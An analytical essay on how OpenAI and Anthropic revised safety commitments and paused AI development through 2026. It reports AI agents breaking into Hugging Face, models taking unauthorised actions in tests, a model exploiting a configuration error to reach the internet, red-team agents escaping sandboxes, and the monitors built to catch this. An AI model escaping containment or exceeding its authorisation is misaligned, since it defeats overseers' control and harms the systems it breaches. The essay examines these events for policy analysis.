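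*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that the 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. But OpenAI had already used nearly the same words to describe its mission in 2018, in a document that included a section on safety.

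### The promise to stop competing

That document was the Charter, in which OpenAI made an unusual promise. It was worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for precautions. Under certain conditions, it would therefore "stop competing with and start assisting" another project:

- The other project has to share OpenAI's values and care about safety.
- It has to come close to building AGI before OpenAI does.
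- A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with details left to case-by-case agreements.

OpenAI's promise to step aside and help a rival that is close to building AGI applies only if the rival is careful. If a careless company were about to build AGI, OpenAI would be free to race it, and the argument that someone worse would otherwise get there first would be a reason to do so. Stepping aside for a careful rival wouldn't delay AGI and might bring it forward, because the two teams would be working together, but neither would have to skip safety tests to beat the other.

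It would also be hard to tell when the promise applied. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and are a few weeks apart. The rival meets the typical trigger, but nobody can tell whether it will build AGI first. OpenAI would also judge whether the rival was careful enough. Elsewhere in the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

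OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the promise as one of the safeguards in the company's structure. Another was a cap on investors' returns, so that nobody would be tempted to launch something catastrophic for unlimited profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025.

The promise may also have lapsed. It doesn't appear in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), and Desmarais (2026) concludes in *OpenAI just changed its principles* that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But the Charter stayed on the company's website after the new principles came out, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. In the principles, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". This could apply even if no rival was ahead, but Altman doesn't present it as a commitment or specify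 what would trigger it.

### Anthropic's bet

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls its decision to build AI anyway "a calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave that position to others.

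Anthropic gave another reason in its March 2023 essay "Core Views on AI Safety". It argued that some dangers may appear only in systems close to human level, so researchers who want to study them need access to very large models. The company added that if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, its job would be to collect the evidence and warn governments and others so that they could prevent dangerous AI.

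Anthropic would need research access even if it had no rivals, but that need doesn't require it to sell its models or to be first, since researchers could learn a lot from models slightly behind the best. The bet about rivals supports being at the frontier only if AI is coming regardless, and each well-funded company that joins the race makes that more likely.

Anthropic also writes in the constitution that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. So it accepts that more restraint by everyone would be an improvement, and denies only that Anthropic stopping by itself would be one.

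### Could a board choose to stop?

People who doubt that a company would ever stop developing advanced AI can point to November 2023, when OpenAI's board removed Altman and had to take him back five days later. On paper, this board was better placed to choose restraint than almost any other, because it belonged to the non-profit that controlled the business. OpenAI had also declared in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", so it had to put humanity's interests ahead of its investors'.

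On 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive: the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the researcher Helen Toner, and the entrepreneurs Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no examples.

OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would fall apart without Altman, which they thought would betray its mission. According to The New York Times, Toner answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. In a letter to the board, employees cited the remark as a reason for the directors to resign.

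Toner's remark follows from the Charter. If the aim is for AGI to benefit humanity, and the company has become an obstacle to that, then closing it serves the aim. But closing OpenAI wouldn't have stopped the work. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter threatening to accept. The researchers would then have continued their work at a much larger company, without a non-profit board above them.

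Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Investors pushed for Altman's return, and some considered suing. Sutskever signed the letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. When Altman came back, D'Angelo was the only one of the four to stay on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became its chair.

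People still disagree about whether the dismissal had anything to do with safety. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis, said no specific disagreement about safety caused it. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery, but other sources denied that the board received such a warning. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that the directors hadn't acted out of concern about product safety or the speed of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the firm's findings.

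Two months later Toner said in a podcast that Altman had misled the directors for years, including about the company's safety processes, and that they had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Taylor replied that the investigation had already settled the matter. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a director who can't trust what she is told about safety tests has a safety problem as well as a problem with candour, even if she doesn't object to any particular product.

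Sutskever gave more details under oath in October 2025, as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the other directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He confirmed that Toner had said something like the reported remark. He testified that he could imagine agreeing with it in extreme circumstances, but not in the circumstances they were in.

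Sutskever also described talks about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. According to press reports in 2023, the board had approached Amodei, but Sutskever didn't know which side had made contact first. He opposed the idea, remembered other directors as more favourable, and said the talks failed because of practical obstacles. A merger would have closely resembled the Charter's promise to join a careful rival, but the talks were prompted by a leadership crisis rather than a judgment that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

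The crisis was only an indirect test of restraint, because nobody has shown that the directors wanted to slow down. They might also have kept more support if they had explained themselves. But a board that did want to stop would face the same difficulty, since its employees could leave for a competitor.

OpenAI's rules have changed since then. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation, which may pursue a public purpose as well as profit, and the non-profit still appoints its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions, including that a safety committee can halt the release of a model. The committee can do this without dismissing anyone or risking the whole company, so its power is easier to use than the one the directors had in 2023, if its members are willing to use it.

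### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of conditional promises about which safeguards its models need. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, the company would first need stronger protection against misuse and theft. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

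Anthropic's 2023 policy barely addressed rival developers. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception, under which it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the danger would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

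Version 3, from February 2026, removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests often can't show whether a model is dangerous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low. It can't prove that the risk is high either, and laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before they end.
- Governments have moved slowly, and American politics has turned towards competitiveness and growth.
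- One company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND considers it "currently not possible" to protect a model from the most capable state hackers.

None of these shows that pausing would be a mistake. If tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, that is a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases. The 2023 policy already included a promise to pause if a safeguard was impossible, and Anthropic removed that promise just as it began to expect that situation.

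Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on the selection argument. The company fears a situation in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones carry on. It admits that this "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, but only for "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that contribute to a doubling of the speed of AI progress. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed doesn't count as doubling its speed.

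| Situation, once such models are near | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Every competitor that has or will soon have one can make such an argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| At least one of those competitors can't | Nothing definite, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

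It warns about the last situation, which could easily occur. Suppose four competitors are close to building such a model, and each independently has an 80% chance of being able to argue convincingly that it is safe. The chance that all four can is only 41%. If even one cannot, that careless company frees Anthropic from any duty to delay.

### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's safety rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework*, cover three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

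In April 2025 the company added a clause for the case where a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but only if:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did;
- the change doesn't "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it announces the change publicly;
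- its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

80,000 Hours paraphrases OpenAI's clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well." The clause is narrower than that, and its reasoning is sound. If a would-be terrorist can already get instructions from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI may protect nobody by refusing him. A refusal is more likely to help if OpenAI's model is better than the rival's, or if he would have given up after being refused once.

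The conditions offer less protection when several companies follow the same rule. For example, a careless release might create a 5% chance of catastrophe, and four other companies might each relax their safeguards in response. If each adds half a percentage point, which it considers too small to matter, the chance rises to 7%. All four can also keep stronger safeguards than the careless company while making their own much weaker than before.

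OpenAI can sometimes take rivals into account without using the clause. When its safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider, among other things, how much danger other companies' models already create. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce that part of the judgment publicly.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's revision on one point. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has acted before lowering its own requirements, and it stressed this order in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the post introducing the change. Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected rivals to be careless later.

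### Does the argument excuse whatever a company wants to do?

Critics object that any developer can say its rivals are worse, and then use the argument to justify entering the field, keeping up with the leader, and dropping any safety rule that gets in the way. A promise that lapses under competitive pressure is also least likely to hold when people need it most. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders consider the 2026 revision a broken commitment, and that some now regard all such promises from AI companies as worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic can't keep one.

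A more technical complaint is that OpenAI's safety rules never committed it to much. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the 2025 version clearer than the old one, but noted that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

Anthropic replies that its old rule addressed the wrong quantity, because what matters to the public is the total danger from all developers. It says it could have kept the rule by defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always meet them, but chose to be open about the problem. It now has to publish reports on the dangers of its models, including where it falls short of its own advice to the industry, and some of these reports go to outside reviewers. Anthropic also says the policy made it build better protections against misuse,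 which it put into use in May 2025.

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says it put itself at a competitive disadvantage by suspending training of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, go further and argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

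### What evidence would settle it?

A company that sincerely fears careless rivals builds powerful models, and so does one that only wants the profits, so most of what the companies do is consistent with either motive. The cases that help tell the motives apart are those where following the argument would conflict with the company's commercial interest.

If OpenAI builds AGI only to keep it from someone worse, it should be content to let an equally careful rival that is ahead get there first, as it promised in 2018. OpenAI could make that promise testable by naming the rivals it considers careful enough to assist. If no rival ever qualifies, however strong its precautions, the critics are probably right.

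Another is a danger that has little to do with rivals, such as a company's newest model escaping from test environments when keeping it in use inside the company would speed up research. Competitors' bad behaviour doesn't make that model safer to run, so a company that cites competition to justify running it is using the argument as an excuse.

It would also help if someone other than the company decided whether it had kept its rules. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of leaving out required safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that had reached the High level for cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. That July, OpenAI models involved in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reportedly worked alone for days. OpenAI had also written in the framework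 that it expected to update it before any model reached the Critical level. By August, when Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, the company thought its Astra model might already have reached that level.

Anthropic has promised that outsiders will review, about once a year, whether it follows its main procedures. The reviewers can catch a skipped step, but they won't judge whether the outcome was safe. OpenAI's November proposal has a similar gap. It would base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom notes that OpenAI calculates the published scores with its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

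Anthropic observes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its 2023 policy, which supports its claim that a careful company at the frontier raises standards. But companies can also follow each other in lowering standards. Anthropic wrote its exception for cases where rivals are careless in October 2024, and OpenAI published its own six months later. That doesn't prove copying, since both companies faced the same pressure. To find out whether a careful competitor makes the industry safer, researchers would have to compare the safeguards that companies actually use over several years, not just count how many have a policy.

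Finally, a company that can't stop alone because of its rivals should want a law that binds them all. Both companies have asked for common rules. OpenAI's November proposal appeared hours after Amodei set out legislative proposals on the pace of development, but OpenAI's left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. A company gives up little by supporting regulation in general. It would be much more convincing if it backed a specific bill that delayed its own next model, and kept backing it when it was ahead.

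## What happened when AI companies held back?

AI companies have several times withheld a finished model or stopped training one, although no law required it. These delays were short compared with the bans and long pauses some campaigners want, but they are the most direct evidence of what a developer loses and gains by waiting.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a version less than a tenth that size. The company feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

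OpenAI lost no sales by holding back the full model because it had no product to sell yet. The decision mostly hurt other researchers, who couldn't check OpenAI's results, and some accused the company of exaggerating the danger to get attention. OpenAI used the time to study the model with several universities. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's texts at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's texts.

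By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its caution may have prevented misuse, but the August version was already public and wrote text almost as convincing as the full model's. More likely, GPT-2 was less dangerous than OpenAI had feared.

Two graduate students at Brown University used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing to train a model the same size as OpenAI's. They published it in August, more than two months before OpenAI released its own. A student in Munich had also planned to publish a copy, but he changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere, because he wanted careful release to become normal. OpenAI's example persuaded him, but it took only one other team to make a comparable model public.

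### A chatbot kept for research

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. "Core Views on AI Safety", an essay by the company, says it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it because it didn't want to speed up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the product reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when Claude stood out less from the models already public.

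By delaying, Anthropic probably lost the chance to own the first famous chatbot, though nobody can say how much revenue that would have brought. The setback wasn't permanent, since in September 2026 Karpf described Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row.

Anthropic did not release Claude in the summer of 2022, which may have delayed the rush that followed ChatGPT by a few months. But its restraint did little to reassure its rivals. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours of an Anthropic chatbot were one reason OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT. A company that holds back can still make others race if they don't know it is holding back.

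### The pauses of 2026

GPT-2 and the early Claude were finished models, and their developers mainly had to decide whether to let the public use them. But OpenAI was only testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Anthropic's models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests. Keeping a model from the public doesn't prevent accidents like these, so both companies stopped some of their internal work as well.

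| When | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk training and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
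| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date known |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | No end date known |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, it tries tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage is risky when the model can use tools, because it may learn to get the reward by cheating or by breaking into a system.

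OpenAI also paused in August because Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this perhaps the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it spent the time separating research systems from the internet and from each other. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach, staff are supposed to stop the activity unless they can rule out a breach within 30 minutes.

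OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, although its testers couldn't say whether the model was safe. The pause therefore improved the security around Astra but didn't establish how the model would behave.

On 20 September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had only started introducing its new security rules in August, so the incident doesn't prove that the rules were useless, but the rollout was clearly unfinished when training resumed.

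OpenAI paused training again and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their test environments and reached the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed training on 1 October. It also reported them to the software's maintainers, so the pause helped protect the software's other users. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but a more capable model might be able to find a more difficult route.

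The public learned that training had resumed on 23 October about three weeks after it happened, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A competitor that wanted to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have needed to know sooner.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. This is the clearest case of a company giving up a product because of a safety test, but shelving a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. The effect on OpenAI's revenue isn't known.

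### Anthropic's delays

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic was still insisting its safety measures were good enough for it to carry on. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore have behaved more alike that summer than their public statements suggested. By the time it disclosed the pause, Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). One safeguard automatically blocks any action that looks like an attempt to escape from a test (Fortune, 2026).

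Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't far enough along by then. It says no incident prompted the delay. Staff used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The count doesn't show how many of these problems a model could have used to escape. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers moved from improving models to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following them. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up some of the lost time.

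Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one does. A 14-day wait would then lose less than three days' work at the old speed, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry would lose 12 to 18 days' work. Researchers can keep using the older models during the wait, so it slows the acceleration without stopping it.

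One discovery suggests a benefit of keeping models private for a while. Anthropic disclosed in November that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack recent encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it worried cryptographers enough to form an emergency group, Ya Libnan reports. The group could start work before the public had access to the models.

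### What did the pauses cost?

OpenAI wrote in August that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no amount in either statement. Its most precise figure is for monitoring, which continues after a pause ends and takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

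*AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went ahead and raised $81.3 billion on 19 November. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. Investors evidently didn't treat the delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading is weak evidence because prices move for many reasons.

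The effect on rivals is hard to measure, since Google might have released its autumn models anyway. There is no public estimate of how many customers either company lost by pausing. It is also hard to know whether the pauses deprived any patients of a treatment, since the companies kept their existing models available and nobody knows what discoveries the delayed ones would have led to.

Pausing may put a company at a greater disadvantage as AI does more of the research. 80,000 Hours argues that a month's pause now puts competitors about a month ahead, but that a competitor whose AI did all its research could make several months' progress in that time. The company that paused could also move fast once it resumed, so it might remain only a month behind, but the gap between the two companies' models would be much larger during that month. This gap matters most if a month is long enough for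 the leader to do something its rival can't undo.

### How the call for a slower pace spread

In July, while the companies were deciding what to do about their own models, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. A copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories from leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They were concerned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wanted the option of slowing down together, because a company or country that slowed alone would lose ground, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

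John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. This would save time, though it would raise the competition problems that led to the antitrust suit.

In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave a blunter warning. He told the BBC that at the current rate of progress there was a strong chance that "we could all die in the immediate future", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. He gave a reason to slow down, but he discussed only the danger of building too fast and didn't address the concern that China would use the time to overtake the United States.

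Amodei tried to take both dangers into account in his essay of 12 September. He wrote that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knew the harm a delay could do. But he had become convinced AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of misaligned agents like the one in the July incident might be able to take over the internet, which could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

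He proposed three steps, which companies and governments wouldn't have to take strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast AI may advance, with governments' help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

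Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Evaluators with access to a company can discover that it is moving too fast, but their access doesn't itself slow the company down. Evaluators matter more for the later steps, because companies are unlikely to trust a limit on the pace of development unless someone checks that the others are observing it.

Amodei thought the pause the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers he later feared. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's September pause gives his view some support, since OpenAI's agents found real security flaws in 11 days. But fixing a security flaw is easier to verify than aligning a model, so we can't infer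 from that pause how much progress researchers could make on alignment in two years.

### The other companies agree

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies all backed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday. Sam Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, and he also promised to let in evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support as well.

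Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against criminals who want to use a new model. It would do little about the danger that worried Amodei most, because the July incident began inside a company's own tests, and a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

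Agreeing also required little of the companies at first, since none had to slow down until the others did. OpenAI's September pause was stronger evidence of sincerity, because OpenAI stopped its own work without knowing what its rivals would do. But the pause followed a security failure, so it shows more about how OpenAI reacts to an incident than about whether it would slow down without one.

### Washington and Beijing refuse

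President Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that people were stirring up fears of things that wouldn't happen, so he saw abstaining as the main danger. His argument depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, which Amodei and Coxon doubted.

The two sides also disagree about how much time the United States has. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that they could slow down without giving up the American lead. If the lead is only 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, they could slow down for part of that time, but a two-year slowdown would need China's cooperation.

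The Chinese government called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the country out of global rule-making. Beijing and Trump were therefore both complaining about losing ground in the competition between China and the United States.

Amodei had given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he wrote that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. China would be agreeing to slow down while remaining behind. Americans could see the chip controls as making a slowdown less dangerous because they protect the American lead, but that protection also makes the plan look to Chinese officials like a way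 of keeping China behind.

### From September to December

Despite their refusals, the United States and China reached some smaller agreements. On 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. A warning could keep one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. They would also hold a continuing dialogue, which the Americans called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and they planned another exchange by November. But neither country agreed to train smaller models or to let inspectors into its data centres.

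Four days later, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a responsible committee on their boards. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor might expose a company that ignores its own rules, but the accord doesn't limit how fast any company may develop AI.

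In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. The next month METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. This supported Amodei's claim that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The speedup is also a reason a voluntary delay might not last, since a company using the same kind of help gains more from each week its rival waits.

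By the end of November, Amodei had decided that voluntary steps weren't enough. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and pace the development of the most advanced models. OpenAI proposed common limits the same day and said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global agreement to keep humans in control. By then, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had concluded that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

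At the beginning of December, neither the companies nor the United States and China had agreed on a joint limit on the pace of AI. Anthropic planned to begin pretraining its next model in January unless its safety work fell behind, and OpenAI did not promise in its statement to wait for Anthropic.
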